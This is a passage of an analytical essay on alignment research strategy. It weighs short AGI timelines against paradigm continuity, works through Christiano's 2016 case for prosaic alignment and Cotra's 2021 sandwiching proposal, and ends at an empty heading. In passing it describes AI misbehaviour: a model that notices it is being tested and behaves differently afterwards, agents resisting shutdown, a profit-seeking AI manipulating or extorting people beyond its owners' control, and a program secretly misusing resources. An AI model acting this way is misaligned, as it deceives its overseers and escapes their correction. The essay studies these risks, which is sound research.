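# Whether short timelines or paradigm continuity justify alignment research on current AI models

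## The two beliefs and a way to tell which one supports a research choice

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people want them to. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) describes the problem as "ensuring that AI systems help to bring about futures that humans prefer". This is difficult because developers train a modern AI model on large amounts of data and then observe how it behaves, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Much of the research aims at systems that do not exist yet: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

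Since nobody can experiment on such a system, researchers have to study something else instead. One option is present-model work, which means running experiments on AI models that already exist. For example, *Value Leakage* (2026) studies how a large language model's own values silently shape its answers. Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks trained on text that power ChatGPT and Claude.

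Another option is theory meant to hold for any AI. Researchers working on corrigibility, for instance, study how to specify an agent's goals so that it lets people correct it or switch it off. With almost any goal, an agent will achieve less if it is shut down, so it has a reason to resist. This reasoning holds whether or not the agent runs on a neural network.

A researcher can also bet on a specific future architecture. Steven Byrnes studies how to give good motives to an AGI that would learn and plan roughly as a human brain does, using algorithms that nobody has written yet.

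Many alignment researchers who favour present-model work hold two beliefs. The first is a short timeline, an estimate that AGI or transformative AI will arrive within about five years. The second is paradigm continuity, the belief that developers will build the first transformative AI within the current paradigm of training neural networks with large amounts of computation and data. Paul Christiano's older term "prosaic AGI" expresses nearly the same idea, and refers to AGI built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment, the research on aligning such an AGI, includes theory as well as experiments, so it is broader than present-model work.

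### Four combinations

A person can hold either belief without the other. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sorts forecasters into camps that cover most of the possible combinations.

- **Near date, same paradigm.** "Scaling maximalists" expect AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s, mainly from more computation and from AI that helps with AI research. Sarma and colleagues give Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as an example.
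- **Late date, same paradigm.** "Economic skeptics" may accept that today's methods will produce very capable AI soon, but they expect factories, regulators and firms to absorb it slowly, with economic transformation in the 2040s or later. Someone could also expect present methods to succeed slowly because data or money runs short.
- **Late date, new paradigm.** The more doubtful of the "paradigm shift advocates" think that today's methods have fundamental limits and that AGI may not arrive until the 2050s or later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stands near this end.
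- **Near date, new paradigm.** This combination is almost empty. The closest case is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence but has said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates.

Paradigm continuity is different from gradual progress, though the two are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues list whether current approaches suffice and how fast capabilities will rise as separate questions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) starts from an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI is doing part of the work. It extends several trends in today's systems and forecasts a very steep rise in capability within about a year. Those extrapolations don't require a new kind of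 AI, so the forecast combines paradigm continuity with abrupt progress. Progress could also be gradual through a change of paradigm, for example if a new architecture started out weak and took twenty years to overtake the old one.

### How wide is the current paradigm?

Whether a forecast counts as continuous depends on where one draws the border. The narrowest common border encloses only LLMs. A wider one encloses deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks of any sort. The widest takes in any method that turns large amounts of computation into ability through automatic learning and search, as opposed to knowledge that engineers write in by hand. The same forecast can fall inside one border and outside another:

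| How the first AGI works | LLMs | Deep learning | Large-scale learning and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger LLM with more training | continuous | continuous | continuous |
| A neural network that learns abstract representations of the world by observing it, as LeCun proposes | discontinuous | continuous | continuous |
| Programs that an evolutionary search discovers, with no neural network | discontinuous | discontinuous | continuous |
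| Rules and facts that engineers write by hand | discontinuous | discontinuous | discontinuous |

LeCun's case shows the confusion this causes. Sarma and colleagues class him as a paradigm shift advocate, but also write that everyone in that camp expects the path to AGI to run through deep learning.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow AGI, draws a more detailed line between the current paradigm and a new one. It defines the current paradigm as training a large transformer (the neural network design behind today's LLMs) to predict human-made data, fine-tuning it in several stages, and then leaving its parameters fixed. It counts much longer memory, learning that continues after release, and training for decisions in interactive environments as "evolutions" of this paradigm. It reserves "paradigm shift" for more dramatic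 changes, such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures. The line is still blurred, because the report lists explicit representations of world models as a possible shift but robust internal world models as an evolution.

A researcher choosing a project needs to know whether future models will keep the features that the result depends on. Suppose an experimenter finds a way to catch deception by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The method requires a model that reasons in text, so it could fail on LeCun's design even though that design is deep learning. A finding about how training by reward produces unintended goals depends on much less, and might still hold if language models were abandoned altogether. An argument for either project based on paradigm continuity therefore needs to specify which features will continue.

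### Why the beliefs travel together

The success of language models is evidence for both beliefs. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi, the alignment researcher Abram Demski noted that the writing of OpenAI's models rose from roughly elementary-school level in 2018 to undergraduate level in 2023. Progress might have stalled there, because a model that imitates human text has human performance as its ceiling. But the companies changed their methods twice. In 2022 they added training on human judgements of answers, which raised the ceiling to what people can recognise as good. In 2024 they added training on problems whose answers a computer can check, which raised it again. Demski took these changes as a sign that developers can get past obstacles without starting over, which favours both a near date and continuity. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't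 overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, adds that the four drivers of progress he had identified in March 2025, all parts of present methods, were still working in October 2026.

Short timelines also make paradigm continuity more likely because they leave less time to replace deep learning. If AGI arrives in 2029, a replacement would have about three years to go from an idea to the largest systems in the world, whereas arrival in 2050 would leave time for several replacements.

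Doubt about the paradigm pushes the date back in the same way. Tsvi argued that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that people have found few of them, and that success on familiar tasks is poor evidence of success on truly novel ones. Demski agreed that LLMs of the time did badly on novel tasks and needed far more data than people do, and that these weaknesses would suggest a later date if they persisted. The argument about novelty now looks much weaker. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI results that include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. These results do less to weaken the argument about data.

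Short timelines may be weaker evidence of paradigm continuity than they seem. Demski suggested that LLMs might keep some basic limitations and still become good enough to speed up AI research greatly. If so, automated researchers could invent and scale a replacement for LLMs much faster than people could.

### Where each belief stands in late 2026

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all judged that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their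 AI Timelines*, which answered in April and May 2026, expected much slower progress. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, and by 2050 at 50%. The best-known figure on the paradigm comes from the AAAI survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. The Decoder reported that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. More recently, Genewein and colleagues described a "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm, as they define it, is insufficient for human-level AGI.

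The panel's date is probably too late. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much. The panel's answers fit that pattern. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel also used a demanding definition of AGI, which required a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

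The 76% figure is weaker evidence against continuity than it first appears. It dates from early 2025 or before. AAAI let people choose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "current AI approaches" covers. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's remark that "just scaling up LLMs" will not lead to human-level AI, but that remark concerns only the narrowest definition of the paradigm. A respondent who expects AGI to be a neural network with better memory could answer "unlikely" and still believe in continuity if the paradigm is defined as deep learning. The consensus that Genewein and colleagues describe has the same ambiguity, since they expect evolutions of the paradigm to supply at least some of the missing pieces.

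### A test for research choices

To find out which belief supports a preference for present-model work, it helps to write out what makes any research agenda valuable. Let *s* stand for a scenario, such as "AGI in 2030, built from neural networks". The value of an agenda *a* is then a sum over all scenarios:

V(a) = Σ P(s) × L(s) × F(a, s) × T(a, s)

*P* is the probability of the scenario. *L* is leverage, or how much good a unit of work does if that scenario occurs. *F* is the chance that the agenda finishes in time, which depends on its lead time, or how long the work needs before anyone can use the results. *T* is transfer, the share of the results that still applies to the AI system developers eventually build.

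The date mainly affects *F*. A theory that needs fifteen years has almost no chance of being finished before an AGI that arrives in four, while a series of six-month experiments has a good chance. The paradigm mainly affects *T*. Experiments on LLMs may lose most of their value if AGI turns out to be something else, while a theorem about all agents would keep its value. But a near date can also raise leverage, because fewer people will have worked on the problem before it matters. The paradigm can also affect *F*, because a researcher who bets on a future architecture cannot run the decisive experiments until someone builds it.

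Within a single scenario *P* and *L* are the same for every agenda, so they cancel when one compares two of them:

V(experiments) / V(theory) = (F of experiments / F of theory) × (T of experiments / T of theory)

A short timeline raises the first ratio, and a new paradigm lowers the second. If experiments are eight times as likely as theory to finish but their results transfer only an eighth as well, the two are worth the same. A short timeline is therefore a reason to prefer quick work, but quick work on the wrong kind of system may still be worth little.

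We can tell which belief supports a research choice by changing one, holding the other fixed, and checking whether the best agenda changes. If work on current models remains the best agenda when the expected date of AGI moves from 2030 to 2050, but not when the paradigm is expected to change, the choice depends on continuity. If it remains the best agenda in every case, something else supports it, such as the quick feedback from experiments.

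Holding the other belief fixed takes some care, because the two are correlated. Suppose a researcher gives continuity a 90% chance if AGI comes soon and a 50% chance if it comes late. Assuming a later date then lowers the expected transfer of present-model work, but only because continuity becomes less likely. A fair comparison keeps the chance of continuity the same at both dates.

### The premise that neither belief supplies

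Work on present models also depends on the assumption that results on weak models hold for stronger models of the same kind. The share of a result that transfers to future AI is the share that survives a change in the kind of AI, multiplied by the share that survives a change in its strength. Paradigm continuity ensures only that the first share is high. For example, a safety method could work on a model too weak to notice when researchers are testing it. A stronger model with the same architecture may notice, behave well during the test, and behave differently afterwards.

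Evidence that AI improves predictably with scale only modestly supports this premise. Genewein and colleagues report that performance often follows approximate power laws as developers add computation, data and parameters, though simple versions of these laws sometimes break down. They also note a dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly in larger models, though some may be artefacts of how researchers measure them. These findings concern task performance, and a safety method could stop working at some level of ability even if performance improved smoothly.

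A short timeline does not supply this premise either. The difference in ability between a 2026 model and AGI is the same whether developers take two years or twenty to close it. A longer timeline supports the premise better, because researchers can repeat their experiments on each stronger generation of models and find out which results hold. Under the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, researchers would have only about a year to do that before AI took over the research.

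## Christiano's 2016 argument for working on prosaic AGI

On 19 November 2016, six years before ChatGPT, Paul Christiano published a blog post arguing that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He claimed only that AGI had a more than 10% chance of being prosaic. He argued that the research was worth doing despite this uncertainty, partly because much of it would carry over to other kinds of AI and partly because of when AGI might come. Short timelines and paradigm continuity enter his argument at different steps, so it is possible to remove one and see how much of the conclusion is left.

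Christiano expected developers to train a prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. A computer has to be able to calculate the reward, which is easy for profit but hard for everything shareholders care about. He imagined an automated company trained to maximise profit. At first it makes cheaper widgets, and the shareholders benefit as long as they control its hardware and its reward. A far more capable version could also influence government policy and manipulate or extort people, and eventually neither its owners nor the law could restrain it. People might agree to use only deliberately weakened systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few defectors might overtake everyone else.

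### Starting before the AGI exists

Christiano argued against waiting until AGI is closer and researchers know what it looks like. A prosaic AGI by definition needs no new idea about intelligence, so building one would not give alignment researchers such an idea. In 2016 a programmer could already write code that might produce a superhuman reinforcement learner, given enough computing power and a lot of tuning, but nobody could write code that might produce an aligned one. Developers would go on to learn many details, such as which architectures and optimisation methods work best, but the alignment proposals of the time hardly depended on those details. Christiano allowed that having the AGI at hand might make researchers several times more efficient, but he did not think it would give them the ideas they lacked.

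He also put a limit on how much value research loses when the details are unknown. In the extreme case, every possible architecture needs a completely different solution. A researcher who spends the next hour on the likeliest architecture, which has probability *p*, then gets a useful result with probability *p*. Knowing the right architecture in advance would make a useful result certain, so it would multiply the expected value of the hour by 1/*p*. If the likeliest architecture has a 40% chance, the factor is 2.5. This is an average, and a researcher who chooses the wrong architecture gets nothing. The factor is small only if there are few serious candidates. With twenty equally likely designs, it would be 20. Christiano thought that the details most likely to matter were large architectural choices, and that there were not many of those.

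Christiano's argument does not depend on when AGI arrives, because if researchers can work on the problem now, they can do so whether AGI is five years away or fifty.

### Why the work would matter

Christiano's figure of "more than 10%" was a minimum. He saw no convincing argument against prosaic AGI. He also thought the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation do surprisingly well compared with methods that require an understanding of how to think. Ten years later, the same general approach has produced systems that prove open conjectures in mathematics, and a minimum of 10% looks very cautious.

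He then argued that the work would keep much of its value even if AGI needed a new idea, because whatever people build will probably use many of the same techniques as a prosaic AGI and share the problems that come with them. He was less sure of this in 2019, when the research group AI Impacts asked him about it in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He said that if AGI did not come from searching for a policy that works well in practice, his solution might be "totally useless", or it might share subproblems with the solution people needed. He leaned towards shared subproblems. Even aligning expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, seemed to him to involve much of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn. He offered no test of this, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it before a non-prosaic AGI exists.

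His last reason concerned timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times more important if AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later, and he thought an early AGI was much more likely to be prosaic.

| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Researchers can make progress on prosaic AGI now | The paradigm |
| AGI has a better than 10% chance of being prosaic | The paradigm |
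| Much of the work would survive one qualitative change | Neither belief; it assumes high transfer, which makes the paradigm matter less |
| An hour of work matters ten times more if AI comes within 15 years | The date |
| An early AGI is more likely to be prosaic | Both |

### How much the date adds

Some invented probabilities can illustrate the effect of the tenfold weight. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of coming soon, a 50% chance of being prosaic if it comes soon, and a 10% chance of being prosaic if it comes late. The total chance of prosaic AGI is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18%.

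If each early scenario counts ten times, the early scenarios together weigh 2.0, half of which is prosaic. The late ones still weigh 0.8, of which 0.08 is prosaic. Prosaic AGI then accounts for 1.08 out of 2.8, or about 39% of the total weight, more than double its share without the weighting.

If AGI has an 18% chance of being prosaic at either date, however, the weight multiplies the prosaic and non-prosaic early scenarios equally, and the prosaic share stays at 18%. A near date makes all alignment research more urgent, but in this argument it favours prosaic work only if an early AGI is more likely to be prosaic than a later one.

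| Chance that AGI comes soon | Chance of prosaic AGI if soon | Chance of prosaic AGI if late | Prosaic share, unweighted | Prosaic share, tenfold weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 20% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% | 49% |

The prosaic share cannot exceed 50% in any of these cases, however large the weight, because 50% is the highest chance of prosaic AGI at either date. The last row is closer to the views of people who now expect AGI within a few years. The weight raises their prosaic share only a little, since early scenarios already account for most of their estimate.

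Christiano's other steps also limit how much the date can add. Suppose that half of the value of prosaic work carries over to a non-prosaic AGI. In the first row, the expected value of the work is 59% of what it would be if prosaic AGI were certain, and the tenfold weight raises this to 69%, an increase of about a sixth. Without this carryover, the weight more than doubled the figure. The more confident someone is that the work carries over, the less reason they have to care about the date or the paradigm.

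The correlation is less secure than the 2016 post suggests. If an early AGI is more likely to be prosaic, then learning that AGI will not be prosaic should make an early date less likely. With the numbers above, it would lower the chance of AGI soon from 20% to about 12%. But when AI Impacts asked Christiano to imagine learning this, he said he had no strong view about whether his timeline would get shorter or longer, and that it would depend on what he had learned. This makes sense, because AGI is probably further away if present methods have stalled, but may be closer if someone has found a much better method.

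Christiano did not hold a short timeline either, but he kept working on learned systems. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he gave a 5–10% chance that AI could do most of what people do much faster within ten years, about 25% within twenty years and 50% within forty. The fifteen years in his 2016 post and the ten years in this forecast both end in late 2031, so he was giving the scenario with the tenfold weight a chance of 10% at most. If the example used 10% instead of 20%, the prosaic share would be 14% without the weight and 31% with it.

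### Is ten the right weight?

Christiano based the factor of ten on "simple heuristics" about diminishing returns. If AGI comes early, people will have done less work on the problem, so additional work would do more good.

To illustrate one way of getting such a number, assume that the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the total hours that everyone spends before AGI arrives. If the field stays the same size, thirty years of work contains three times as many hours as ten years, so an hour matters three times as much when AGI is ten years away as when it is thirty. If the field grows by 10% a year, the factor is about 10, and at 25% a year it is about 97. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives a historical growth rate of 10–25% a year for the effective altruism community, from which much AI safety work came. Ten is therefore a reasonable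 guess, but a small change in the growth rate changes it greatly.

Leverage also depends on more than diminishing returns. In a note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare three scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The good done by preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in the chance of takeover multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover occurs. Arguments for focusing on near dates usually consider only the reduction in risk, but MacAskill and Taylor also estimate the value of the future.

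They assumed that nearly all of this value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that several kinds of failure would each rule such a future out. Each author guessed the chance of avoiding each failure, given that the world had avoided an AI takeover and the failures listed before it, and then multiplied the chances together. For 2027 and 2035 the guesses were:

| Failure to avoid | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
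|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Another catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Too few people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
| People fix their values too early, or fail to strike bargains between value systems | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| **Value of the future without takeover** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.044** | **0.068** |

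Taylor and MacAskill differ about fivefold on how good the 2027 future is, mostly because of the row on values. Leverage depends only on the ratio between the dates, and they are closer on that. A future without takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's numbers, and 54% more on MacAskill's, mainly because slower progress gives institutions more time to prevent a small group from seizing power. The value is lower for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because both think China is more likely to lead by then and that concentrated power is more likely under Chinese leadership.

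Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in a 2035 scenario should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could lower it by at least 1.29 or 1.54 points there. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately meet this condition, and recommend that they focus on near dates. They are less convinced that funders do, because funders will struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and recommend that they focus on dates closer to 2035.

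Christiano's 2031 cutoff falls between the two scenarios, so his weight of 10 can be corrected by dividing it by their ratio. A ratio of 1.29 or 1.54 gives a weight of about 7.8 or 6.5, which slightly lowers the prosaic share in the worked example, from 39% to about 36% or 35%. The larger uncertainty is whether the original weight of 10 was right. MacAskill and Taylor judge that the advantage of near dates for direct work exceeds 30–50%, but they do not say by how much. If the corrected weight were only 2, the prosaic share would be 23%.

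They put little trust in their own figures. They call the document a rough research note and describe several of the inputs as "illegible guesses". They had first expected the future to be worth more the later AGI came, and they write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the shortest timeline look best. That result would raise the weight on near dates instead of lowering it. They still stand by their method of counting the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

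Some of the usual reasons for giving near dates more weight are really about the paradigm. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists predictability as one, since people have a better idea of how developers will build AGI if it comes soon, while a later AGI might follow a long slump and use something other than LLMs. This is a good reason to expect research aimed at an early AGI to fit it. But anyone who includes predictability in the leverage of near dates and also assumes that results transfer better to an early AGI has counted the same advantage twice.

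### A target that allows different methods

The word "prosaic" describes the AI that researchers want to align, not how they should study it, and Christiano's 2016 argument pointed away from experiments. If something other than a lack of experimental detail was holding the existing proposals back, more experiments would not have helped them much. He wrote that researchers would need some good ideas before they even knew which experiments to run. He did recommend "working with a concrete model that we have available now", but in context this means a concrete picture of how AGI might work, which is as useful to a theorist as to an experimenter.

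Christiano's own main proposal, iterated amplification, was theoretical. It starts with a weak agent that is already safe. Many copies of the agent work together on problems that one copy could not solve, developers train a new agent to do what the group does, and the cycle repeats with the stronger agent. The scheme relies on present-day machine learning to train each new agent. Christiano and his critics at first debated on theoretical grounds whether it would keep the agents safe.

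One of those critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that a group of safe agents may not be safe as a whole. His example was a group of copies that each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He did not see how they could invent an advanced method for training neural networks unless each copy was carrying out steps of a larger program that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then have no influence on what the program did. Christiano replied that the obvious way to settle the matter was an experiment on simple tasks where the two expected different results, since machine learning at the time was far too weak to test Yudkowsky's example. Here an experiment became useful only after theoretical work had led to a specific disagreement.

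Christiano's career shows the same mixture. He ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, then pursued the same goal at the Alignment Research Center, where his work became more theoretical. In a later podcast interview, *Paul Christiano - Preventing an AI Takeover*, he discussed his research into a new proof system that might help with alignment by explaining why a model behaves as it does.

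The 2016 post contains the start of an argument for working on current models. It says that having the AI at hand might make researchers several times more efficient. No system available in 2016 resembled AGI, but today's models may be close enough to provide some of that gain already, depending on how similar they are to the eventual AGI in kind and capability.

### The objection that prosaic AGI cannot be aligned

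Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, accepted that AGI might be prosaic but drew the opposite conclusion, because they thought aligning it was probably infeasible. They thought the most likely route to a safe AGI was to understand intelligence much more deeply first, and that people who built AGI without that understanding would be in serious trouble. On this view, the chance of finishing in time in the value formula is close to zero for prosaic alignment at any date, so even someone certain of paradigm continuity could see little point in the research.

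Yudkowsky's criticism of amplification includes a more modest version of this view. Suppose a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send phone signals. A careless team can train on the easy test alone, while a careful team also has to solve the harder problem. Yudkowsky did not call this unsolvable, but he thought it very plausible that difficulties of this sort would together add two years to developing a safe system, by which time someone else might have built an unsafe one.

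Christiano's first reply in 2016 was that nobody should be confident the problem is infeasible. Showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible approach, and no argument he had seen came close. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that, in his experience, well-defined problems about algorithms usually turn out to be either provably impossible or solvable with a moderate amount of work, and that a few failed attempts are weak evidence of impossibility. He put the chance that researchers would solve the problem completely on paper in advance at one in three or higher, and thought MIRI would put it close to zero.

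He also argued that the work would be worth doing even if MIRI was right. Strong evidence that nobody can align prosaic AGI would give people reason not to count on catching up on alignment after building it. It could also persuade AI developers to change course or agree on limits, which a few researchers' shared intuition could not. This benefit depends on the evidence being convincing. Christiano told AI Impacts that if the problem were insoluble and nobody could ever explain why better than MIRI already had, he might become almost as pessimistic as MIRI.

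The two sides also disagreed about what to do instead. MIRI's agent foundations research studied idealised agents, covering questions such as how an agent should make decisions or reason about mathematics it has not yet worked out. In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano said that most of the difficulties with his own scheme would also affect this research, so working on it seemed to him to postpone them. He could see it solving them mainly if people planned to build AGI without large-scale machine learning, which he called "a very serious handicap". Giving up machine learning is a handicap only if it is the best way to build AGI, so the case against MIRI's approach becomes weaker if another method overtakes it.

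One development since 2016 somewhat strengthens Christiano's case. He pictured a system trained mainly to earn reward, but developers now train their models on human text first. Forethought suggests that this could make the current paradigm unusually safe, because these models, unlike a system trained from scratch to win strategy games, gain a deep understanding of human values that later training can build on. However, a model that understands human values may still not act on them, and MacAskill and Taylor still think a takeover is more likely if AGI comes soon.

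## Cotra's 2021 proposal for experiments on existing models

In early 2021 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose causes include reducing risks from AI, proposed that researchers practise alignment on existing models. She gave transformative AI only even odds of arriving by about 2050, but she expected that methods much like those of the time would be enough to build it, given enough computation. Her case combines paradigm continuity with a distant date, so it helps show how much of the argument for work on current models holds without a short timeline.

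### A distant date without a new idea

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when a developer could afford it. She measured computation in floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as an addition, and used the human brain as a rough guide. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that a program equivalent to the brain would need about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Cotra assumed 10¹⁶ for a transformative model, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. If the model resembled the largest networks of 2020, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

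The computation needed for training is then:

C = F × H × K × Pᵅ

*F* is the number of operations per second and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* × *Pᵅ* is the number of training examples, which grows with model size at a rate Cotra took from research on existing networks. *H* is the "effective horizon length", or how long the model has to act before it gets any feedback on its performance. This is very short for a model that predicts the next word, but may be a full ten-minute game for one that plays StarCraft.

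Cotra was most uncertain about *H*. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so her median estimates of *C* ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. A year contains about 32 million seconds, so raising *H* from a second to a year multiplies the computation by 32 million. If the computation that developers could afford doubled every year (an invented rate), this would delay transformative AI by about 25 years. The whole delay would be a wait until developers could afford the longer training run, which would not require a new idea.

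Some of her other estimates were not based on scaling up current networks. One was the number of operations a brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴. Cotra gave this estimate less weight because a model that learned as efficiently as a child would require "a real break from how machine learning works". Another was the total computation in the evolution of nervous systems, in case developers had to repeat evolution's search. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she also assigned a 10% probability to all the estimates being much too low.

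In May 2021 Cotra described the premise behind her forecast to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*: if developers suddenly received an amount of computation within this range, they could work out how to train a transformative model within a few years. Breakthroughs might bring the date forward, but her forecast did not require any. Someone who gave this premise a 10% chance of being true would get at most a 10% chance of transformative AI this century from her model.

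Cotra changed the spreadsheet during the interview to see which assumptions mattered. She had assumed that the 10% chance of needing something more would shrink to 3% by 2100. Keeping it at 10% lowered the chance of transformative AI by 2100 from about 80% to 70%, and mostly affected the later decades. Removing all improvement in algorithms affected the earlier dates more, lowering the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 20% to 12%.

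The estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be the weakest part of the forecast. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was 200%. Over five years, improving by 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 4, while improving by 200% a year multiplies it by 243. Underestimating algorithmic progress makes the forecast date too late even if the paradigm is right.

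### Getting a model to do its best

Cotra's proposal started from a weakness of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text about illness and could probably have given better health advice than strangers on a web forum. But it was trained to continue text plausibly, so it tended to answer as a random internet user might. Cotra called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it had the potential to outperform some large group of people at a particular task. She wanted researchers to find ways for people to get the best advice such a model could give, even when they had less medical knowledge than the model.

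Researchers would have to work with an existing model rather than make it larger. They would also have to choose a task on which success is hard to define. Go would not qualify, because a program can learn it from wins and losses without human judgement.

It is hard to know whether a model is doing its best when it knows more than its supervisors. Cotra's answer was "sandwiching", which places the model between people who know less than it does and people who know more. For health advice, an experiment could go as follows:

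1. Doctors rate a model's answers, and researchers train the model on those ratings. The result sets the standard to reach.
2. Researchers train another copy with ratings from people who have no medical training. These people may use any help that would also work in other fields, such as a second model that explains technical terms, or a procedure that splits a hard question into easier ones. The doctors contribute nothing at this stage.
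3. Doctors compare the two models. If the second is as good as the first, the help has made up for the supervisors' ignorance.

Nobody could run the first and third steps on a model that knew more than every doctor. Cotra hoped that a technique that worked for several subjects and several levels of expertise would also work on such a model.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought that most projects would avoid the hard part and produce models whose answers only looked good to non-experts. He compared the problem to that of a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law. Even with an excellent lawyer, the owner can get a worse contract than an owner with legal training would, and in Wentworth's view people had found no good solution in centuries of trying. Cotra replied that few people had worked on the problem for AI, that it might be anywhere from "pretty easy" to "very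 hard", and that attempts at sandwiching could lead to the missing ideas.

### What her reasons depend on

Cotra's post gave no date for transformative AI, and used short timelines as a reason only once. She expected that people would eventually develop most of the practical knowledge anyway, but thought that speeding this up would be especially valuable if there was little time left. Her other reasons do not require a near date:

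| Reason for the experiments | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| They build practical knowledge, such as how to choose and train human judges | Continuity; a near date adds urgency |
| They can test proposed long-term solutions and may lead to new ones | Continuity |
| They may reveal early forms of deception while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe | Continuity; a later date leaves more time to study them |
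| They produce better assistants for research and policy before transformative AI arrives | Neither, provided that today's kind of AI becomes useful first |
| Funders and other researchers can judge the results more easily than those of conceptual work | Neither |
| Many software engineers could contribute after 6–12 months of retraining | Neither; a later date gives the field more time to grow |

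Much of the case depends on the first three reasons. Cotra thought that finding or testing long-term solutions would account for between a third and three quarters of the value. But these reasons assume only a narrow kind of continuity, in which developers still train AI partly on human judgements and the people judging know less than the AI. The work could still be useful for a new architecture if those conditions held.

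Filan asked Cotra what experiments could teach that theory could not. She answered that the first reasonable method might work, once people had learned how to train the judges and how much data to collect. In that case the theory would be easy, and most of the remaining work would be practical. If alignment needed a major new idea, developers would still need practical skills to apply it, so she thought the experiments should go on alongside theoretical work.

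This argument supports doing some experiments but does not show that they are better than theory for any given researcher. Christiano had led an experiment of this type at OpenAI. According to Cotra, he considered such work among the best that large numbers of people could do, but thought his own theoretical research was a better use of his time. Researchers who already worked on large neural networks were more likely to call such experiments the best thing they could do. Differences in skills explain this better than differences in beliefs about AGI.

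Cotra also noted that until about 2019 researchers had no access to a model that could outperform people at a task like giving advice, and that most alignment agendas began before then.

### From summaries to stronger models

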